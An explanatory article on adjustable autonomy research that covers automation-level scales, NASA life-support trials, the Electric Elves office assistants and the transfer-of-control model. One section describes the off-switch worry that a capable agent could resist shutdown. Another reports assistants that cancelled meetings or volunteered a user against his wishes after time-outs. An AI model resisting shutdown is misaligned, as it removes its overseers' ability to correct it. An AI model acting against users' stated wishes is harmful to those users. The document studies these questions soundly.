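# Adjustable autonomy and transfer of control: what the research found and how it bears on the off-switch problem

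## What adjustable autonomy means and where the research came from

Adjustable autonomy is artificial intelligence research into software agents and robots that change how much they decide for themselves while they run. Such a system makes some decisions alone, leaves others to a person, and may take back a decision it has handed over. Most of the work dates from the late 1990s and after, and most of it comes from multi-agent systems, the field that studies how groups of programs, often working with people, act together.

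In a typical problem, a research group meets at two o'clock, and each member has a software assistant that keeps the member's calendar and messages the other assistants. At five to two one member is not in the building, and her assistant has to tell the group whether she will arrive on time. It can guess from her location and calendar, or it can send a question to her phone. Her answer would be more reliable than a guess, but she may be driving, and the group may wait for a reply that never comes. If the assistant guesses wrongly that she is not coming, the group may go ahead without her. It can also postpone the meeting by fifteen minutes, which gives her time to answer but disrupts everyone else's afternoon.

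Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe this as the hardest and most frequent decision that their assistants faced in the Electric Elves, a system that ran in their own research group at the University of Southern California. (The article came out in 2002; 2011 is the date of the online copy.)

### The vocabulary

In this literature, an agent is a program or robot that observes its situation and chooses actions to pursue a goal. It is autonomous about a particular decision if it makes that decision without waiting for anyone else. The same assistant can be autonomous about ordering lunch but not about cancelling meetings. Adjustable autonomy means that the agent changes, while it runs, which decisions it makes itself and which it leaves to people or other agents.

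In a transfer of control, one party gives another the right to make one particular decision, and only that decision. An assistant that asks its user to decide about the two o'clock meeting keeps running, still reads her calendar, and may later take the decision back.

Definitions differ on who does the adjusting. Scerri and colleagues write of entities that vary their own autonomy. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, allow a human user, another system, or the autonomous system itself to change the level. Their "level" covers how complex a command the system can execute, how many of its subsystems it runs, how long it operates alone, and under what circumstances it will override manual control. On this definition, a rover that refuses a harmful command from its operator has more autonomy than one that obeys, so giving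 a machine more autonomy can include letting it overrule people in more circumstances.

Expected utility, the usual measure for choosing between guessing and asking, is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example for the meeting, a correct announcement is worth 10 to the group, a wrong one is worth −20, and the assistant estimates an 80% chance that its user is coming. Announcing that she will come has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If she is certain to reply, asking her produces the right answer but subtracts 2 for the interruption, so it scores 8 and the assistant should ask. Now suppose she replies only half the time, and silence leaves the group waiting, which subtracts another 10. Asking then scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−12) = −2, and the assistant does better to guess.

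This kind of comparison covers a single choice, but in the meeting problem the assistant can ask, wait, postpone and ask again. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model for problems that unfold over several steps. It lists the states the world may be in (five minutes to go, question sent, no reply yet), the actions available in each state, the chance that an action leads to each possible next state, and the rewards and penalties along the way. An algorithm uses these to compute the best action in every state, counting later consequences as well as immediate ones.

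### Undersea arms, Mars crews and a run of workshops

Engineers had been dividing jobs between people and machines for decades before anyone spoke of adjustable autonomy. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, splits the years from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then mathematical models of the whole control loop, including the human operator, and finally computers that helped operators make decisions or carried those decisions out.

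Supervisory control came out of that last phase. A machine with its own sensors and computer does the moment-to-moment work, while a person gives it occasional instructions, watches, and steps in. This changed operators' daily work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs that gave people "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

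Undersea work was one of the places where the question became practical. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could build a robot that would handle one-off jobs alone. The compromise was the teleoperator, a remote vehicle or arm under human control, with a computer to help. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people fared with such machines at different degrees of automation. Their report is the source of a ten-level scale that later writers have repeated ever since. In paraphrase:

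1. The person does the whole job and leaves only the execution to the computer.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. It also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. It selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. It selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. It selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
7. It does the whole job and then always reports what it did.
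8. It reports only if the person asks.
9. It reports only if it judges that the person should know.
10. It decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

Level 6 is the last one that gives the person a chance to prevent a particular action. From level 7 upward, the levels differ only in how much the person finds out afterwards. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) still treat the scale as the canonical example of its kind. They add that authority can be divided differently for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a single number can't fully describe it.

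Dorais and colleagues start from the complaint that designers usually fix a system's level of autonomy in advance, or at best offer a switch between manual and automatic. They wanted a system that moves among many levels during operation.

In the 1970s, engineers at MIT distinguished between sharing control and trading it. A person and a computer share control when both work on the same task at the same time, and they trade control when one hands the task over to the other entirely. Trading was the precursor of the transfers of control that agent researchers later studied.

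Another line of research came from planning software and user interfaces. In a mixed-initiative system, the person and the program both have goals and can both make decisions about how to reach them. The person might state goals and preferences, the program propose a plan, the person object to part of it, and the program try again. Scerri and colleagues see this work as closely related to adjustable autonomy, but with the convenient assumption that the person is always there to answer and usually nobody is in a hurry.

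That assumption fails for a crewed mission to Mars. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so controllers on Earth cannot steer a rover for long or step in quickly when a pump fails. The crew would not have time to take over the work either. Dorais and colleagues point out that a space shuttle flight had dozens of people monitoring its systems around the clock, while the reference plan for Mars gave each crew member about one hour a day for monitoring, maintenance and repair, over some 600 days on the surface. Software would have to run the base, but the crew would also need to disable some or all of it to calibrate a sensor, replace a part or deal with something unforeseen.

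NASA had tried a version of this on the ground. In the autumn of 1997, four people lived for 91 days in a sealed chamber at the Johnson Space Center while plants in a second chamber turned their carbon dioxide back into oxygen. A control program managed the flow of gases day and night for 73 days. An engineer could switch off the automatic control of either gas, rearrange the flow by hand, and then switch the automation back on. The program did not overwrite human commands while manual control was active. In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support workstation. The new gas system needed six to eight hours of shift work a week, plus further hours for burning waste and harvesting crops. The two figures don't cover exactly the same work, but Dorais and colleagues report a significant cut in workload. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures* (Schreckenghost,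 Bonasso and colleagues, 2008) describes later technology from the same center for raising automation step by step without compromising human safety.

Adjustable autonomy became a research programme around 1999. That spring, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium at Stanford on agents with adjustable autonomy, where the examples included oil refineries. The Agents conference included a workshop on "autonomy control software" later that year. A workshop in Melbourne in 2000 covered teams with adjustable autonomy, and another workshop in 2001 covered autonomy, delegation and control.

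### Four early rules for handing over

The central problem for these researchers was when an agent should hand a decision to a person. Asking interrupts the person, but deciding alone risks a bad decision. Scerri and colleagues collect four answers from the earlier literature. Eric Horvitz and his colleagues had the agent hand over whenever asking has the higher expected utility. Gunderson and Martin, who studied maintenance robots, considered only the robot's uncertainty and had it give up control whenever that was high. Scerri and colleagues cite Dorais and colleagues for the rule that the person decides if an autonomous error could do significant harm. Ferguson, Allen and Miller, who built the planning assistant TRAINS-95, had the agent hand over decisions it was unable to make.

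The attribution to Dorais and colleagues is a generous reading, because their Mars paper contains no rule about harm. They argue that a controller that calls on a person for help is easier to design than one that handles every situation by itself, which is closer to the rule about ability.

These rules also give different results in practice. An assistant that considers only uncertainty will interrupt its user over a trivial choice between two sandwiches, while one that considers only possible harm will interrupt her over a disaster that has almost no chance of happening. In principle, expected utility can cover the other three rules, because it represents uncertainty as probabilities, harm as a large negative value, and incompetence as a low probability of being right, but these numbers are hard to get.

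Scerri and colleagues object that these rules are all one-shot, meaning that the agent either decides alone or hands over the decision and waits, and keeps to that choice even if the person never replies. In the meeting example, where the person replies half the time, suppose that the assistant asks, waits a few minutes, and makes its own guess if it hears nothing. If it loses 1 point for waiting without a reply, its expected score is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (4 − 2 − 1) = 4.5, which is better than guessing at once (4) or asking and waiting indefinitely (−2). A planned sequence like this is called a transfer-of-control strategy, and the 2002 article is best known for this method.

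### A later question about control

In all of this work, the person's authority was never in doubt. When engineers at Johnson switched off automatic oxygen control, they sent their commands through the program they were overriding, and they could rely on it because its builders had designed it to accept those commands. In the 2010s, AI safety researchers began to worry that a highly capable agent might not let people stop or correct it. An agent cannot achieve its goal once people have shut it down, so one that plans well may find a reason to prevent shutdown, even if no one gave it a wish to survive. In this discussion, an off switch is any way for a person to halt an agent. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or influencing it.

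People who know both literatures disagree about whether research on adjustable autonomy anticipated the off-switch problem. An assistant that works out whether to leave a decision to its user clearly resembles the robot in the off-switch game, a 2017 model in which the robot works out whether to let a human switch it off. Mirsky and colleagues, writing for the multi-agent research community, describe a present-day assistant that must decide which appointments it may move without permission. They call the choice of when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control one of the "established problems in adjustable autonomy". Their list does not include stopping an agent that would rather continue, which people on the other side of the disagreement consider the whole of the safety problem.

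The other dispute is about why AI safety papers seldom cite research on adjustable autonomy. If the two fields were studying the same problem, safety researchers passed over a worked-out mathematical model and months of experience with a deployed system. The missing citations are much easier to explain if the problems differ.

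## The Electric Elves deployment and its early failures

The Electric Elves system gave each member of Milind Tambe's research group, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, a personal assistant that ran day and night from June 2000. The trial involved about ten people in one office. The group named every assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for the system. The agency was interested in agents that could keep track of soldiers and sailors in manoeuvres involving thousands of troops, according to *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001), an article from USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school.

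### What each Friday did

A Friday needed some idea of where its user was to judge whether she would make a meeting. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) lists the sources Friday used: her calendar, her computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and, outside it, a GPS receiver connected to a Palm VII, a wireless handheld organiser. If she seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday messaged her phone or organiser to ask whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without her. It passed her answer to the other Fridays, which informed their own users.

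A Friday could also act without an answer from its user. USC Viterbi describes a day when Tambe got stuck in traffic while collecting a visitor from the airport. His Friday detected the delay from GPS data, and the Fridays postponed his meeting without him doing anything.

The agents found speakers for research meetings by auction. Each Friday agent submitted a two-part bid indicating whether its user was capable of giving the talk and whether she was willing. An auctioneer agent or the human team leader then picked the speaker. The Friday agents also ordered lunch by fax from nearby restaurants and posted each user's whereabouts on a web page. A shared teamwork program called STEAM enforced rules that linked people's roles, such as requiring everyone attending a meeting to arrive at the same time. Because of these links, one agent waiting for an answer could delay everyone at a meeting.

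Scerri and colleagues applied adjustable autonomy to four decisions:

- whether the user will attend a meeting on time
- whether to close an auction and assign the speaker
- whether the user is willing to take on an open role, such as giving the talk
- whether to order lunch, and what to order

The lunch decision hardly belongs on the list. Scerri and colleagues say they handled it more simply than the others, and Chalupsky and colleagues put meal orders among the decisions that Friday still made "without any autonomy", by which they mean that it asked the user.

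### Two decision trees and a time-out

The group's first design borrowed from CAP, a program from the early 1990s that learned a person's habits and advised on scheduling meetings. Like CAP, each Friday learned its user's preferences with C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees. A decision tree is a set of branching questions that leads to an answer. A hypothetical tree might check whether the user is in the building, then whether the meeting starts within ten minutes, and end in "delay the meeting". C4.5 builds the tree from past examples. It splits them on the attribute that best separates cases with different answers, then repeats the process on each part.

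To collect training examples, Friday recorded a dozen attributes of the situation whenever a decision came up, then asked its user what she wanted done and whether she wanted it to make such decisions by itself in future. C4.5 used the answers to the first question to learn a tree that chose an action, and the answers to the second to learn a tree that chose whether to ask. In operation, Friday consulted the tree about asking first. If the result was "act alone", it carried out the action that the other tree recommended. Otherwise it sent the user the question and waited.

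Early tests were promising, but users sometimes didn't reply. The design had no next step for that case, so Friday kept waiting while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The group then added a five-minute limit. If the user hadn't replied by then, Friday acted by itself, using the action tree.

The decision tree that determined when Friday should ask had learned from users' own statements about which decisions they wanted to keep. The time-out therefore applied only to decisions that Friday predicted the user did not want it to make, and it let Friday make them anyway if she was busy for five minutes. The limit was also the same for trivial and serious decisions.

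In the invented meeting example, asking, waiting and then guessing scored 4.5 only because the guess at the end was worth 4 points. If the guess is worth −10 and everything else stays the same, the score becomes 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−10 − 2 − 1) = −2.5, which is slightly worse than the −2 for waiting indefinitely. The value of a time-out therefore depends on the decision that follows it, and Friday's fallback decisions came from the trees.

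### Four failures

Performance improved with the time-out, and the group put the system into continuous use. Scerri and colleagues list four "dramatic failures" that followed.

Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the director of his division because C4.5 had drawn too broad a rule from its training examples. The design had no protection against this, since the decision trees didn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Wrongly cancelling a meeting with the director counted the same as wrongly cancelling a chat with a colleague.

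In the next failure, the Friday belonging to David Pynadath, another of the article's authors, cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting. The time-out caused this failure, because after five minutes without a reply Friday had to make a decision it was not competent to make. A short postponement would have caused little disruption and given Pynadath longer to reply, but the design did not treat postponement as a way to gain time.

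Another Friday agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It was correctly applying a learned rule, and each postponement was reasonable by itself. But the rule did not account for the nuisance to the other people in the meeting, and Friday did not plan ahead, so it made many short delays when one long delay would have done the same job.

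The last failure combined two of these faults. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give. Chalupsky and colleagues, who tell the same story without naming him, explain that C4.5 had built an incorrect rule from a few examples. Friday asked its user first, but when no answer came in time, it followed the rule.

Scerri and colleagues concede that C4.5 might in theory have learned to avoid all this with a very large amount of training data. One person's calendar is a poor source of that data. The decisions that most need examples, such as whether to cancel a meeting with a director, are rare, and each missing example may cause the user to lose a real meeting. CAP's task was easier because it only gave advice, and a person can ignore bad advice.

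### Seven months with the redesigned agents

The group replaced the decision trees with Markov decision processes, so that each Friday compared the harm of a mistake with the harm of waiting. According to Scerri and colleagues, a number of people began using the system regularly every day only after this change. Ten people used it heavily between June and December 2000, and five to ten Fridays were usually running at a time. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings in that period, and others had more than 250.

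Chalupsky and colleagues describe the same deployment, but several of their figures differ:

| | Scerri and colleagues | Chalupsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | ten | nine |
| Meetings monitored | nearly 700 | 1,128 |
| Meetings delayed | about half, for most users | 285 (25%) |
| Delays made by the agent alone | usually half or more, per user | 230 of 285 (81%) |
| Auctions for a speaker | seven | eight |
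| Auctions closed by the agent | five | six |

Neither article explains the gap in the number of meetings. The two teams may have counted monitored meetings differently but roughly agreed on the delays. If the 285 delays came out of 700 meetings, the share would be 41%, not far from "about half". Scerri and colleagues also include regular meetings that were called off, for instance because of travel, and they count repeated delays of one meeting only once. On either set of figures, the agents made a large share of the changes themselves, and people made many of the others by hand.

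The share of meetings delayed is hard to interpret because neither article compares the delays with what would have happened without the agents. Researchers may often be late, or the agents may have been too quick to postpone.

The auction dates are a smaller problem. One table by Scerri and colleagues dates all seven auctions to 2001. Another dates three of them to 2000, on the same days of the month and with the same numbers of bids. The year 2000 is almost certainly right, because it falls within the main period of use. After December 2000, people moved away or graduated and fewer users remained, so an auction with nine bids in July 2001 would be surprising. The first table also lists two auctions on 3 August, with different winners. Chalupsky and colleagues date the later one to 31 August, which fits a weekly meeting better. The eighth auction they report took place on 21 November.

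People stepped in to choose the speaker twice, on 6 July and 19 September, and both articles attribute this to exceptional circumstances such as a visitor. The agents closed the remaining auctions, once after only four bids. On 27 July they gave the slot to a group member whose bid marked him as willing but not capable. Both articles treat this as a sign of flexibility, but a critic might call it a mistake, since the agent's own records rated him as unqualified.

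### What users gave up

Members of the group no longer had to e-mail one another to recruit a speaker or announce that they were running late, but some felt that they had less privacy once a web page showed their location all day. The credit card numbers that Friday used for lunch orders also raised security concerns. Scerri and colleagues noticed that some people had begun to arrive a minute or two early for meetings, in case their agent decided that they were late and postponed the meeting.

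Coming to meetings early to prevent a mistaken delay was a minor inconvenience, and the other attendees may even have liked the punctuality. But it means that people were working around a decision they did not trust the agent to get right. It also affects the figures, because the mistakes that users prevented this way were not counted.

Tambe, Bowring and colleagues designed the Electric Elves project to study coordination among software agents. In their 2008 retrospective, *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, they put privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons. They describe both, along with adjustable autonomy itself, as research issues they had not anticipated.

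The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, now lists the deployment as *Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms*. The entry describes assistants that violated their users' privacy and could not follow office norms. Its only source is the 2008 retrospective, so it is not independent evidence.

### How much the deployment proves

Most of the people who judged the system had built it or worked with those who had. The 2002 article's three authors were all users, and together they won four of the seven auctions listed in its table. Other users included students and colleagues in the same group, which USC Viterbi described as "using themselves as guinea pigs". Such users know how to correct an agent that goes wrong and have reasons to be patient with it. Scerri and colleagues' report that most users felt comfortable with their agents is therefore weak evidence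 of how an ordinary office would react.

The deployment also had no control group, and the claims about fewer e-mails and less waiting have no earlier counts behind them. The daily message totals that both articles plot over the seven months are good evidence that the system ran for a long time, which was an achievement for agent software in 2000, but they can't show that it saved anyone time. The trial with the decision trees is even less well documented. Neither article reports how long the trial lasted or how many decisions the trees made, so readers can't work out how often the old design failed.

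Scerri and colleagues say their most emphatic evidence of success is that the new agents never repeated any of the four mistakes. But by a rough calculation, a failure that does not occur in 700 independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3 in 700, at the usual 95% confidence. With 100 meetings a month, that rate would mean one serious failure every two or three months. The real meetings were also not independent, since the same few people attended many of them.

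The designers also knew about the four mistakes when they built the replacement. They set a large penalty for a wrongful cancellation, so that Friday would ask before cancelling, and an infinite penalty from the fourth rescheduling of a meeting onwards. Scerri and colleagues credit the agents' planning for ending the five-minute delays, because one long delay scores better than many short ones. The agents may well have usually behaved that way, but the infinite penalty would have stopped a meeting from moving 50 times even if the planning had been poor.

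Scerri and colleagues also claim more broadly that the agents made no catastrophically bad decisions of any kind during these months. The remaining errors were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is better evidence than the absence of four known mistakes, because it covers problems the designers had not prepared for. But it depends on the users' own judgement of what was reasonable, which they acknowledge is too subjective to establish whether the decisions were optimal.

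## How an agent computes when to hand over and take back control

The fixed five-minute time limit failed in the Electric Elves office because no single limit suits every decision. The right limit depends on how good the agent's own guess is, how soon the user is likely to answer, and how much her colleagues lose while they wait. Scerri and colleagues built a model that combines these factors into a score for each possible plan, so an agent can pick the highest-scoring one.

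The plans are called transfer-of-control strategies. In the article's notation, A means that the agent decides, H means that it asks the human, and D means that it changes the team's arrangements to gain time, for instance by postponing the meeting. Under H(6)A, the agent asks the human, waits up to six minutes for an answer, and decides alone if none comes. The agent follows the steps in order until somebody makes the decision, so if the human answers after two minutes, it never reaches the A.

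The number of strategies grows quickly when the agent can ask more than one person. With five possible decision makers, there are 625 sequences of four handovers, not counting variations in time limits or D steps.

### The four quantities in the model

A party's decision quality is the expected value of a decision if that party makes it. Someone who is usually right can still have a low decision quality if her rare mistakes are disastrous. Decision quality can also change over time. For example, a user knows better at 1:55 than at noon whether she will make a 2:00 meeting. In the formulas below, decision quality is constant and is written $Q_H$ for the human and $Q_A$ for the agent.

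The agent also needs to know when a reply is likely. The function $p(t)$ is the probability distribution of the reply time, and $S(T)$ is the probability that no reply has arrived by time $T$.

Wait cost, $W(t)$, is what the team has lost by time $t$ because nobody has made the decision. In the office, most of this cost comes from people waiting in a meeting room with no news of the missing colleague. Scerri and colleagues assume that $W(t)$ never falls and that it stops growing at some deadline.

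A D step immediately disrupts everyone else's plans, but it sets the wait-cost clock back by some number of minutes, $v$. If at 2:00 an agent postpones a 2:00 meeting by 15 minutes, the team is back where it was at 1:45, when a missing answer did little harm.

A decision's score is its quality minus the wait cost up to the moment somebody makes it. The expected utility (EU) of a strategy is the average of that score over all the times at which a reply might come. For an agent that decides immediately, there is nothing to average:

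$$EU(A) = Q_A - W(0)$$

If the agent asks and waits for as long as it takes, the score depends on when the reply comes:

$$EU(H) = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt$$

With a time limit, the integral stops at $T$, and a second term covers the case where the human has not replied and the agent decides:

$$EU(H(T)A) = \int_0^T p(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + S(T)\,[Q_A - W(T)]$$

Now suppose the agent asks, postpones at time $s$ if it has heard nothing, keeps waiting until time $T$, and then decides. A decision at a time $t$ after the postponement carries the wait cost from before it, the wait cost that has built up since on the reset clock, and the price of postponing. Together these come to

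$$C(t) = W(s) + [W(t-v) - W(s-v)] + \text{price}$$

and the whole strategy is worth

$$EU(HDHA) = \int_0^s p(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + \int_s^T p(t)\,[Q_H - C(t)]\,dt + S(T)\,[Q_A - C(T)]$$

The published article is inconsistent about the signs of the costs. Scerri and colleagues subtract every cost in their equation for this strategy, as here. But the formula before it adds the cost of waiting after a postponement, and their general table of rewards gives waiting and postponing positive values. An agent that used that table literally would be rewarded for keeping people waiting. The more detailed reward function for the office subtracts both, so the mistake is probably only in the write-up.

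### A worked example: how long to wait for an answer

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from the article. The human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4. There is no deadline, and the wait cost is 0.1 times the square of the number of minutes, which is 0.4 after two minutes and 10 after ten. Reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five minutes, so $p(t) = 0.2e^{-t/5}$ and $S(T) = e^{-T/5}$. With this distribution, a reply is just as likely in the next minute whether the human has been silent for one minute or for twenty.

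Deciding alone is worth 4. The value of waiting indefinitely depends on the average of the squared reply time, which for an exponential distribution is twice the square of the mean, or 2 × 5² = 50. The average wait cost is therefore 0.1 × 50 = 5, and waiting is worth 10 − 5 = 5.

With a time limit of $T$ minutes, the expected quality of the decision is 10 if the human replies in time and 4 if she does not, which averages to $10 - 6e^{-T/5}$. Integrating the wait cost up to the limit, and adding the cost of reaching it, gives $5[1 - e^{-T/5}(1 + T/5)]$. So

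$$EU(H(T)A) = 10 - 6e^{-T/5} - 5\,[1 - e^{-T/5}(1 + T/5)]$$

To find the best limit, differentiate with respect to $T$ and set the result to zero:

$$e^{-T/5}\,(1.2 - 0.2T) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 6$$

At six minutes the expected quality is 8.19 and the expected wait cost is 1.69, so H(6)A is worth about 6.5, more than either deciding at once or waiting indefinitely.

The 1.2 in the derivative is the number of points per minute the agent gains by waiting, since replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 per minute and each one improves the decision by 6 points. The 0.2*T* is the rate at which the wait cost rises. The gain is larger than this rate until six minutes, when the two are equal. After that, the agent loses points by waiting longer.

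The five-minute mean matches Scerri and colleagues' estimate of how long a user in this office took to answer a dialog box at her workstation. They estimated an hour for a user they could reach only on a handheld organiser. If the mean in the example rises to 60 minutes, waiting gains only 6/60 = 0.1 points a minute, and the wait cost is rising that fast after half a minute. The average squared reply time is 2 × 60² = 7,200, so waiting indefinitely has an expected value of 10 − 720 = −710.

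The best strategy for the slow user, H(0.5)A, is worth 4.02, compared with 4 if the agent decides alone. The four quantities do not include a penalty for interrupting people. If the penalty for making the user read the message is more than 0.02 points, the agent should not ask.

The same formulas show what goes wrong when everyone gets a five-minute limit. The last row of this table instead changes the quality of the agent's guess, from 4 to −10.

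| Invented case | Decide alone | Wait indefinitely | Five-minute limit | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reply 5 minutes, agent's guess worth 4 | 4 | 5 | 6.47 | 6.51, at 6 minutes |
| Mean reply 60 minutes, agent's guess worth 4 | 4 | −710 | 2.11 | 4.02, at half a minute |
| Mean reply 5 minutes, agent's guess worth −10 | −10 | 5 | 1.32 | 5.09, at 20 minutes |

In the first case, the five-minute limit is almost perfect. For the slow user, it does worse than not asking, and when the agent's guess is dangerous, it makes the agent stop waiting far too early. Scerri and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their own failed design. They calculate that a five-minute limit scores well when the agent decides about as well as the user, and very badly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much as the agent's.

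### When the agent should take control back

The article's first lemma gives the condition for ending a strategy with A. The agent should eventually take the decision back if, at some moment before the deadline, it expects the further harm from waiting indefinitely to outweigh the benefit of the human's better judgement.

In the worked example, the human's judgement is worth 6 extra points. After $t$ minutes of silence, the expected further wait cost is $5 + t$, so the condition holds from the first minute onwards. H(1)A is worth 5, the same as waiting indefinitely, and slightly longer limits are worth more. The lemma therefore shows that the agent should take control back at some point, but the best time to do it, six minutes, comes from the derivative.

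The printed inequality weights future wait costs by $p(t)$, the chance of a reply at each moment, as estimated when the agent first asked. An agent that has waited ten minutes should instead use the chance given that no reply has come so far. Without that correction, the inequality never holds in the worked example, and the agent would wait indefinitely for 5 points when it could have 6.5.

A wait cost that rises steadily gives a different kind of answer. Suppose it is $w$ points a minute and everything else is as in the first case. The expected utility becomes

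$$EU(H(T)A) = 4 + (1 - e^{-T/5})(6 - 5w)$$

The time limit $T$ appears only in the first bracket, which grows from 0 towards 1 as $T$ increases. If $w$ is below 1.2, the second bracket is positive, so waiting longer raises the score and the agent should wait indefinitely. At 1 point a minute, for example, the score climbs from 4 towards 5. If $w$ is above 1.2, waiting longer lowers the score, so the agent should never ask. At 1.5 points a minute, the score falls from 4 towards 2.5. If $w$ is exactly 1.2, all time limits give the same score.

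This happens because the agent's situation does not change while it waits. Each minute of waiting does the same harm and is equally likely to bring a reply. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it still is an hour later, however much the team has already lost. Scerri and colleagues point out the first half of this result, that an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the user if the reply rate is constant and the harm from waiting does not accelerate.

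The result assumes that the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the user has been silent, which is often false. A user who has not answered for twenty minutes may well be driving. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she cannot reply, and that otherwise her mean reply time is five minutes. At the start, waiting gains half of 1.2 points a minute, or 0.6. As the silence continues, it becomes more likely that she cannot reply, and the gain from waiting shrinks. If the wait cost is a steady 0.4 points a minute, the agent should ask, wait about three and a half minutes, and then decide. So an agent can have reason to take back control even when the wait cost is not accelerating. Scerri and colleagues call the constant reply rate a reasonable approximation for people who move around a lot, but they don't report testing it against the reply times in their logs.

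If wait costs stop growing after the deadline, an agent that has missed it may as well leave the decision with the human permanently, because waiting longer adds no further cost.

### When buying time pays

Suppose the agent in the worked example can also postpone the meeting when six minutes pass without an answer. Postponing loses 1 point and sets the wait-cost clock back six minutes. The agent can't recover the 3.6 points of wait cost from the first six minutes, but postponing puts it in the same position as when it first asked, and the best strategy from there is worth 6.51. Subtracting the 1 point for postponing leaves 5.51, compared with 4 for deciding now.

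The agent has about a 30% chance of getting this far without a reply, so adding the postponement increases the value of the whole strategy by 0.30 × 1.51, from 6.51 to about 6.96. The agent should postpone whenever the delay loses less than 2.51 in value, the difference between starting again and guessing.

Under the second lemma, a D step belongs in a strategy if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than the cost of the step itself. In the version of the model that Scerri and colleagues plot, where wait costs rise exponentially, the benefit is greatest when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. Extra time achieves little if the user is unlikely to answer, and the agent rarely needs it if she usually answers within a minute or so.

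Whether a postponement helps also depends on how the wait cost grows. If it accelerates, setting the clock back means the next minutes add less to it. If it rises steadily, the next minute adds the same amount with or without the postponement, so the team bears the cost of postponing for no benefit. The exception is a postponement that moves the clock back to before the meeting was due to start, when nobody is waiting yet. Scerri and colleagues observe more generally that the slower wait costs grow, the fewer situations justify a D step.

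If one postponement helps, a second might too. The third lemma is that no fixed number of D steps is always best, because any number is optimal for some combination of waiting penalties, reply chances and decision qualities. This is easiest to see when the penalty rises with each postponement, since people who have moved their afternoon once will mind more the next time. If the penalties in the worked example are 1 point for the first postponement, 2 for the second and 3 for the third, the agent should be ready to postpone twice, because 2 is below the break-even penalty of 2.51 and 3 is above it.

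If the agent lost 1 point for every postponement, it would make the same choice every six minutes until the user answered. This resembles the behaviour of the one Friday agent that moved a meeting almost 50 times, but here the agent plans ahead correctly using the wrong penalties.

The three lemmas imply that the agent should sometimes just decide, sometimes just ask, and sometimes follow one of the multi-step strategies the article introduces.

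### From formulas to a Markov decision process

An agent could use these formulas directly by scoring each candidate strategy, but the number of strategies grows quickly, and the situation can change while the agent carries out the one it chose. For example, the user may leave her desk after two minutes, which raises her likely reply time from five minutes to an hour. The group therefore turned the model into a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the agent the best next step in every situation.

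In the basic form of this MDP, each state records who has control of the decision, whether that party has replied, and the time. Time runs in discrete steps up to the deadline. In each state, the agent can wait, take a D step, or hand the decision to any available party, including itself.

The probabilities of moving from one state to another come from the reply distribution. If the human has control, she has either answered by the next time step or not. A D step takes no time, so no reply can come during it, and it always leads to a state with an earlier time. Like the first lemma, the printed table of these probabilities leaves out the condition that no reply has come so far, and it needs the same correction.

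The rewards come from the same four quantities. The agent loses the wait cost for each time step without a decision and incurs a penalty for each D step. When someone answers, it receives the expected quality of that person's decision.

A standard algorithm called value iteration then finds the best action in each state. It starts with a rough value for every state and improves each one by looking one step ahead to the action with the best combination of immediate reward and expected value of the next state. It repeats this until the values settle.

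In the first case of the worked example, with one-minute time steps, the chance of a reply in any given minute is 18%. A reply would improve the decision by 6 points, so waiting a minute gains the agent 1.09 points on average. After four minutes of silence, another minute would add 0.9 to the wait cost, so the agent waits. After five, another minute would add 1.1, so the agent decides. It stops waiting a minute earlier than it would under the continuous formula because this version counts a whole minute of waiting even when the reply comes ten seconds into it. Shorter time steps reduce this error but require more states. The MDP for a single meeting in the office had 2,800 states, mostly because it divided time so finely.

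The process ends as soon as a human replies, so the agent can take a decision back only while the human is silent. The agent does not check the answer, ask a second person or weigh the reply against its own view. In the office version, the designers assumed that every answer was correct. For example, a user who asked for a 15-minute delay was assumed to arrive exactly when the rescheduled meeting began. The process also ends at the deadline, which avoids the odd result about waiting without penalty.

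The office version needed more than three facts per state. It tracked what the team had originally expected, what the team expected now, and what the agent estimated would happen. In one example, the meeting was originally planned for three, the user has asked to move it to a quarter past, and the agent estimates that she won't arrive before half past. For meetings, the agent used her location as a rough substitute for that last estimate.

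The reward function has a term for each way in which things can go well or badly:

- A reply from the user adds the expected quality of her decision.
- Moving the meeting away from its original time costs points, depending on the number of people attending, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting is.
- Keeping the others waiting costs points.
- A meeting that takes place adds points, and adds more if the user attends.
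- Sending the question costs points, and a phone message costs more than a dialog box on her screen.

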